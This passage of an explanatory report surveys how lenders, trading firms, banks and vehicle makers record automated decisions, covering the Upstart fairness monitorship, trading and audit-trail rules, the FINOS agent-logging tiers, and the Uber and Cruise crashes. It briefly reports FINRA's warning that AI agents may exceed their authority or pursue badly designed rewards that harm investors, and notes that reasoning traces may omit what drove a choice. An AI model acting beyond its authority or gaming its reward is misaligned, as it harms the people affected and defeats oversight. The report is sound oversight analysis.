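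To find alternatives, the monitor's software tried many combinations of Upstart's variables, adjusted the training settings and retrained the model each time. It measured accuracy with Upstart's error metric, which covers both defaults and early repayments. The monitor focused on two of the results.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
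| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improves | Improves more, to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Predicting defaults alone | Essentially the same | Misses slightly more defaulters, but wrongly flags fewer people who would repay |

Upstart earns a fee for each loan, so it would gain from either alternative, while its partners would bear the expected losses. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly, which the monitor knew was false. All three models predicted too many defaults in one of the monitor's checks, so the real losses might be smaller.

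The public report omits the approval ratios and the existing model's total error to protect confidential information. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much fairness would improve for each additional point of error.

### How much accuracy may a lender give up?

US regulators and courts had not set a number. Under the legal test the monitor applied, a lender could break the law by keeping a model that disproportionately harmed a protected group if a less harmful one could reasonably serve its business needs as well.

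The monitor based its threshold on how much the existing model's error varied between subsets of the data. The average error over five subsets had a standard error of 10 points, so the monitor would accept an alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points higher. It reasoned that Upstart had already accepted this much uncertainty when it deployed its own model. Model 2 met this test and Model 4 did not.

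Upstart instead compares two models on the same subsets and tests whether the difference between them is consistent. Suppose the existing model's errors on five subsets are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's error is five points higher on each. The averages are 500 and 505, and the standard error is about 7. The monitor would accept the alternative because the difference in averages is smaller than the standard error, while Upstart would reject it because it did worse on every subset.

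Upstart's comparison is the better way to test whether a model is less accurate, because it removes the variation that affects both models. However, it doesn't show whether the loss matters in practice, which was the monitor's concern. The monitor's range is not a very good measure of that either, since it depends on the number of subsets the analysts choose, which has no effect on a bank's loss from using Model 2. With the 15 subsets that Upstart uses, the monitor calculated a range closer to 5 points, although it thought this was probably too narrow. Model 2 would pass under that range by a fraction of a point.

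A test on later loans gives the monitor more support. The monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans from before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative was 8.9 points worse than the simplified model. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better on two of five subsets. Differences of this size may therefore largely disappear when the models are used on new loans. But the monitor had chosen the alternative's variables using data that included the later loans, and nobody knows how rejected applicants would have repaid.

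Upstart, however, typically wants an improvement of at least one point before it replaces a model, so it may not consider a loss of almost five points trivial. Some other lenders set a limit in advance, such as a 5% fall in a standard measure of accuracy. This is cruder than either statistical method, but an auditor could easily check whether the lender had kept to it.

Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how to treat accuracy. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) reports that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger, but rejected the monitor's approach to accuracy, saying it would unacceptably compromise its models. The monitor replied that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model, because it has tuned its existing model for accuracy. Upstart said its own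 approach could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

Model 2 never went into use. Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended applying the method to later versions instead.

None of this would appear in a rejected applicant's decision record, because Upstart chose between models before the person applied. The change record for each new model should therefore list the alternatives, their error and approval ratios, and the loss of accuracy the lender was willing to accept.

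### The end of the effects test

US lenders now have less legal reason to keep such a record. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test", under which lenders could be liable for unintentional discrimination. The CFPB had already told Congress that it was looking only for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

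Two lawsuits challenge the change. BLDS, a firm that had worked on the Upstart monitorship, joined the one filed in May. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule and that written arguments will continue until January 2027. The Legal Defense Fund represents plaintiffs in a second case, filed in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). If either court restores the effects test, a lender's record of a fairer model that it turned down could become evidence against it, so some lenders may decide that it is safer not to look for fairer models.

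### Which algorithm placed the order?

Trading rules require more identification of the software than lending rules do. Suppose an investment firm's software decides to sell 100,000 shares at about €20 each, and a second program carries out the sale. Selling within ten minutes would push the price down and cost about €8,000. Spreading the sale over two hours would reduce that cost to €3,000 but give the price more time to move. A typical price movement would change the proceeds by €3,000 over ten minutes and €10,000 over two hours.

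The second program scores each sale by multiplying the typical movement by a weight and adding the expected cost, then picks the lower score. With a weight of 1, the fast sale scores 11,000 and the slow one 13,000, so the program sells quickly. With a weight of 0.5, the scores are 9,500 and 8,000, so it sells slowly. The choice changes at a weight of about 0.71.

EU rules from 2017 make exchanges and other trading venues record each order's time, price and quantity, along with any change or cancellation. One field identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and another identifies the one responsible for executing the order. The first field stays empty if a client made the investment decision. Each algorithm needs its own code, which the firm must use consistently and never reuse for another algorithm. High-frequency trading firms must also keep records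 of all their orders for five years.

An investigator could therefore see that one program decided to sell and the other sold within ten minutes. The order record would not include the two-hour alternative, the estimated costs or the weight. The code might not show a change in the weight either, because the same algorithm can run with different settings.

Other rules fill part of this gap. EU firms must record each material change to their trading software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. A change record needs these fields, among others, but a firm might not treat a new weight as a material change. Regulators can also ask a firm to describe its strategies and trading limits. The description would explain what the program generally does, but an investigator would still need the logged weight to explain a particular sale.

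### Clocks and the order of events

Investigators compare records from different firms to establish who traded first, so the firms' clocks have to agree. Under limits set in 2017, high-frequency firms' clocks may differ from international standard time by at most 100 microseconds (millionths of a second), and those firms must record times to the nearest microsecond or better. The limit is one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for trading by voice. A 2025 regulation replaced the original clock rules and extended the duty to firms that publish trading data.

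Even these clocks can leave the sequence of orders uncertain. Suppose two high-frequency firms record orders 150 microseconds apart. If the clock of the firm with the earlier recorded time is 100 microseconds slow and the other firm's is 100 microseconds fast, the orders actually arrived in the opposite sequence. Investigators can be sure of the sequence only if the recorded times are more than 200 microseconds apart, or two milliseconds for firms under the looser limit. Precise times can help show that one firm's order could not have been a response to another's, but they don't show what the software was responding to.

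### An audit trail instead of unalterable storage

In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 governs how brokers preserve their records. For decades, brokers that kept electronic records had to store them in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023, they have been able to use an ordinary system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail instead. The trail must record every change and deletion, identify the person responsible where there is one, and allow the broker to recreate the original record.

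If an employee changes the price on an order from $20.10 to $20.01, unalterable storage keeps the original record. With the audit trail, the employee can make the change, but the system must keep both prices. This protects against hidden changes only if the employee cannot also edit the trail. Brokers may use a hash chain as a safeguard, but the SEC lets them choose the technology.

Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to preserve only the records they already have to make or keep. For a customer's order, these include its terms, the account, and the times the broker received and executed it. None of the required fields records why the broker's software chose a fast sale over a slow one, so a firm could comply fully and have no record of the trade-off.

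### Model-risk guidance without AI agents

For 15 years, US banks based their model documentation on SR 11-7, a 2011 letter from the Federal Reserve. It called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, its limitations and its key assumptions. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced the letter with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which two other banking regulators also issued.

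The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The paragraph on documentation is two sentences long and doesn't list what to record. Elsewhere, the guidance describes documenting "key modeling choices", assumptions and judgements as part of checking a model. These would reasonably include the choice of objectives.

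Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A program that estimates each applicant's risk of default is clearly a model, but a rule that rejects everyone above 20% might not be. That cutoff determines how many good customers the bank will turn away to avoid one default, so a bank that documents only the estimate would leave the trade-off out of its records.

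A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must rely on their own risk management to decide what controls these systems need. KPMG (2026) notes that the regulators planned to ask for public comments on AI models, including agents. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the older material that the same April package withdrew, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The Upstart monitor had cited that bulletin to support replacing a variable with a comparably predictive but less discriminatory one.

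The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, has given them somewhat more direct advice. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their authority, and that their many steps can make outcomes hard to trace. It also warned that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to pursue results that harm investors or markets. FINRA suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, where to involve a person and how to restrict what agents can do. For generative AI more broadly, it mentioned keeping prompts, outputs and the model version. The report creates no new legal duties and does not specify how to record an agent's objectives or rejected options.

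### An industry framework that asks for rejected options

FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, asks for much more in its voluntary framework. Its *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* recommends recording why an agent chose one tool over others, which alternative decisions it considered, and the risks, benefits and trade-offs involved. It also sets four tiers of logging.

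| Tier | What the firm keeps | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic security logs and a written reason for keeping so little | Low-stakes work that people check |
| 1 | Data, prompts, tool calls and outcomes | Moderate stakes, testing |
| 2 | Also the agent's reasoning, written before each tool call, and alternatives where feasible | Decisions that affect customers or need explaining |
| 3 | Also full context, detailed reasoning and tamper-evident storage | High-risk transactions, fully autonomous systems |

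If an agent handled the sale of the 100,000 shares, a Tier 1 log would let the firm reproduce the fast sale. A Tier 2 log might also show that the agent had considered selling over two hours and judged it too risky. An investigator would still need the estimated costs, the price movements and the weight to check that judgement. FINOS does not specifically ask for a weight.

Like any reasoning trace, the written reasoning can omit factors that influenced the model. Generating it also makes the agent slower and more expensive to run, and FINOS advises firms to weigh these drawbacks against the benefit. Firms choose their own tier, so here too the audited organisation decides what the log contains.

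FINOS also claims that Tier 3 satisfies the EU AI Act's basic logging requirement for high-risk systems, but that Tiers 0 and 1 do not. The claim about Tier 1 is doubtful because the Act doesn't expressly require a system to log its reasoning. The Act lets financial firms keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires, so a bank may not need a separate archive.

Some model providers hide their models' internal reasoning from customers. FINOS concludes that firms using such models cannot fully reach Tier 3 and should document the limitation. These firms can still record the trade-off if ordinary software, rather than the language model, calculates the cost and risk of each way to sell the shares. They can then log every option with its figures, along with the weight and the agent's choice.

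## Requirements for automated vehicles and robots

Vehicle rules specify what to store more exactly than the rules for lenders or hospitals do, and some set the number of readings per second. They mostly cover how a vehicle moved and who was driving it. They rarely require a record of what else the software could have done, or why it ranked one manoeuvre above another.

### Crash recorders and driving-mode logs

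An *event data recorder* (EDR) stores a few seconds of a vehicle's motion around a crash. *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the rules for cars and vans. The recorder must save an event if the vehicle's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, if an airbag or similar restraint fires, or if a device that protects pedestrians activates. It stores speed, steering, braking and accelerator position twice a second for the five seconds before the crash. It also stores whether functions such as cruise control and emergency braking were active. It must hold at least three events, and a later event may not overwrite one in which an airbag fired.

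These triggers suit collisions between cars better than collisions with people. If a two-tonne car travelling at 60 km/h hits a 70 kg person, the impact slows the car by only about 2 km/h. Chen and Hynd (2025) warn in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that a conventional recorder may save nothing after a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

A *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD) records whether the driver or the automated system was driving and when control passed between them. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers systems that steer a car and control its speed for long periods without further commands from the driver. It requires a log entry each time the driving system starts or stops, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. Each entry must include the date, the time to within a second,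 a reason where relevant, and a reference to the software version. The regulation sets no minimum capacity, although a footnote recommends room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use.

An investigator may need both the event data recorder (EDR) and the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). An EDR file does not have to include the date or time of the crash, so it cannot be matched to a change record by itself. The DSSAD supplies the missing time by logging when the EDR was triggered.

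China's mandatory standard for these logs, *GB 44497-2024* (2024), took effect in January 2026. A companion standard, *GB/T 44721-2024* (2024), states that every vehicle with an automated driving system must keep such logs.

### The UN's new regulation

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a parallel text that countries such as the United States can adopt into their own law. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026.

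The new rules combine the two kinds of recording. The *DSSAD guidance document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises the guidance behind them. The log should have time-stamped entries for events such as activation, fallback responses and leaving the conditions the system was designed for. When a trigger such as a collision occurs, it should also store detailed motion and sensor data. A correction from April 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

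An investigator would therefore see much of what was in front of the car, but the summary does not mention rejected manoeuvres or their scores. Trade-offs between manoeuvres are more likely to appear in the manufacturer's *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the rules rely more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring in use than on pass-or-fail tests. Like technical documentation under the EU's AI Act, a safety case describes the general policy rather than what happened on one trip.

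Chen and Hynd, who advised the UK government on the data, propose using the logs to check that policy. Their framework looks for inconsistencies between the system's intended actions, its actual actions and its manufacturer's safety claims. This works only if the log contains enough about the system's intentions, and a crash in Arizona shows how much information that can require.

### The Uber crash, second by second

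On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a modified Volvo with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from Uber's logs.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
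| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Other object | Stationary, not in the car's way | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's way | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
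| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Can no longer steer around it; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Delay ends; alert sounds and gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. But whenever the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go, so it often treated her as standing still. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

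The software then waited a second before acting. Uber had added this delay, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the operator could intervene. However, the software did not alert the operator until the delay ended, and the operator had been looking at a phone.

Setting the delay means weighing needless hard stops against late reactions to real emergencies. Suppose the software detects 1,000 emergencies, of which only 10 are real, and waiting a second lets it dismiss 900 of the false alarms. The car then avoids 900 needless stops but reacts late in 10 real emergencies. A designer who accepts this is treating one late reaction as no worse than 90 needless stops. Some delay might be defensible, because needless stops can also injure people, but someone should have to state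 and justify the trade-off.

Removing the delay would probably not have saved Herzberg by itself, because Uber had set two other limits. First, the software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but it had to build up to that gradually. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was roughly 22 metres away and travelling at about 43 mph. Braking from that point would have reduced its speed at impact to about 34 mph with the gradual build-up, or about 17 mph with full permitted braking from the start. The actual speed was 39 mph. Second, if permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the software would only slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

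Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Each of these choices belongs in a change record. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight contributed. Change records would have been direct evidence of how Uber assessed the risks.

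After the crash, Uber removed the delay, kept an object's history when its classification changed, and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. It then ran the revised software on the sensor data from the crash. The software recognised a pedestrian about 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber could run this test only because it had stored the sensor data.

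The standard recorders would have revealed very little. The impact alone would not have changed the car's speed enough to trigger an EDR under Regulation 160. A log that met Regulation 157 would have shown about 19 minutes of automated driving, the operator taking over by steering, and then a collision. Read literally, it would indicate that a human was in control at impact. Because its times would be accurate only to a second, it could not show that the operator had taken the wheel just a fiftieth of a second earlier.

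Such logs can help determine liability. Chen and Hynd explain that in Great Britain, a record showing that the system was in control would make the company behind it legally liable, rather than the person on board. In *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, Doherty (2021) described the UN's work on recorders as having the wider aim of storing data that can "establish the cause of any crash". For the Tempe crash, that data would have had to include the classifications, the predicted paths and the delay.

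### What Cruise did not tell regulators

In the Cruise case, by contrast, the company had the evidence but did not give regulators a full account of it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and it was designed to pull over after a side impact rather than stay where it was.

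A review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Staff planned to rely on the video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted playback in some meetings, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, also left it out.

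California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it later admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report. The record probably contributed to those penalties, since officials could compare the company's statements with the complete video, but only after they knew what to look for.

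### The US crash-reporting order

Cruise had to send those reports under a standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and has since revised. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to companies named on a list, which had 106 entries in May 2026. They must report certain crashes within five days if the automation was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. These are crashes in which someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user was struck. For automated driving systems, which do all the driving, companies must also report crashes after which a vehicle was towed, and send monthly reports of many less serious ones.

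Under the 30-second rule, a last-moment takeover like the one in Tempe does not exempt a crash from reporting. The order does not require the company to list the manoeuvres its software evaluated. The company writes its own description of the crash and may ask NHTSA to keep it confidential. It can be fined up to $27,874 a day for a late, incomplete or untruthful report, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

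In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep its incident reporting order unchanged. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2026) rejects suggestions that companies should report near misses or use independent verification and cryptographic audit ledgers. NHTSA argues that verification would delay reports and burden companies further, and that it can demand more evidence when it investigates. It also considers new design standards outside the scope of a reporting order.

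Quick, unverified reports are useful while evidence is fresh. A company could send NHTSA a hash of its complete log with the first report without delaying the report, which would make later changes to the log detectable. The hash would not have made Cruise mention the dragging. A mandatory question about whether the vehicle moved after the collision would have addressed that omission more directly.

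The order can also make companies whose cars have good recorders look worse. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* cautions that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain. Some cars cannot reliably record whether driver assistance was on. Companies also do not have to report how many miles their vehicles travelled, so a high crash count may reflect a large fleet, better records or worse driving.

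### Proposals to record reasons

Winfield and Jirotka's "ethical black box" would continuously record a robot's sensor data and relevant internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why it caused an accident. For the Uber car, the internal state would include each classification, each predicted path and the start of the delay. For the hospital robot, it would include the score it gave each route. Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues later drafted an open standard for social robots and designed mock accidents in which volunteers play the victim, witnesses and investigators. These exercises could reveal fields missing from the log before a real accident happens.

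At level 3 of the IEEE 7001 transparency standard, a user can ask a system why it has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in another situation. For accident investigators, the levels rise from basic recordings to logs that include the system's decisions and the reasons for them. A visitor asking why the hospital robot took route A needs level 3 for users, which the contrastive explanation built from the robot's decision record would provide. But the standard is voluntary and does not specify which level a product needs, so a manufacturer could meet a low level without recording any reasons.

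Falco and Siegel's 2020 design protects a vehicle's software and data by spreading the audit trail over several layers, including a public blockchain, so that no single company can secretly rewrite it. The trail would help an investigator establish which software version was running and whether anyone had altered the data. It would explain a choice only if the original data included the options and their scores. For the Tempe crash, the black box would have supplied most of the missing evidence, and the distributed trail would have made that evidence harder to dispute.

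Engineering bodies have also written voluntary standards for vehicles. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) defines data to supplement an EDR, because without a human driver the automated system may be the only source of information about how a crash happened.

From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require some robots to be able to record something closer to the reasons for their decisions. The requirement covers machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy. Their control systems must be able to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems and keep it for a year. A hospital robot with three fixed weights would probably fall outside this rule, but one that learned its collision estimates might be covered. Even then, the visitor would have no right to the data under this provision,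 because the data is meant for showing authorities that the machine complies with the law.

### Storage, learned planners and control of the data

Manufacturers can reasonably object that they can't keep everything a vehicle senses. Eight cameras that each take 30 eight-megapixel colour images a second produce about 5.8 GB of uncompressed data a second, or 21 TB an hour. Compression reduces this greatly, but event-triggered logging is still the practical choice for images.

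The options take up far less space than the camera data. If a planner compares 50 possible paths on 10 objectives ten times a second and uses four bytes for each value, it produces about 72 MB an hour, which is as much as those cameras produce in an eightieth of a second. Storage is therefore a poor reason to leave the options out of the log, at least for planners that calculate them.

A recorder's trigger has to catch dangerous events that don't end in a violent impact, and the recording has to start early enough. Uber's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, outside the five-second window in Regulation 160. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule to lengthen the pre-crash recording in US vehicles from 5 seconds to 20, with ten readings a second instead of two. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) describes a proposal to make the UN recorder save an event when a car rolls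 over or its emergency braking activates. The braking trigger would capture some near misses, but it would not have helped in Tempe, where the emergency braking was off.

Other proposals concern what the log should contain. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a 2025 submission by Germany and the European Commission on recording data about objects. If that data included every change in how the vehicle classified an object, investigators could see an error like the one in Tempe without relying on a company's private logs. Japan and the Commission proposed a second phase of additions in early 2026.

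Recording reasons is harder when a neural network goes straight from camera images to a planned path, because it may produce no scores to store. Some developers run a separate rule-based check on the network's paths and can log each rejected path with the rule it broke. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, released in 2025, instead generates a short piece of reasoning along with each path. Like other reasoning traces, that text may omit what influenced the choice.

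Tests can supply some of the information missing from the log. An investigator could replay a recorded scene to the network, moving the pedestrian a metre closer each time, to find the distance at which it starts to brake. Repeating the test with a car close behind would show how much extra risk to the pedestrian the network allows in order to avoid a rear-end collision. However, the investigator would need the manufacturer's software to run these tests.

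That dependence is difficult to avoid. In both the Uber and Cruise cases, the companies designed the formats of the most informative records and controlled the systems that held them. Regulation 160 leaves the tools for reading an EDR to national and regional rules. The European Union requires manufacturers to protect EDR data against manipulation and make it available through a standard interface. Chen and Hynd expect similar requirements for DSSAD data, so that authorised parties can retrieve it in a standard format. An investigator could then read the required fields without the manufacturer's help, but the scores and rejected paths would remain in the manufacturer's private logs until a rule required them too.
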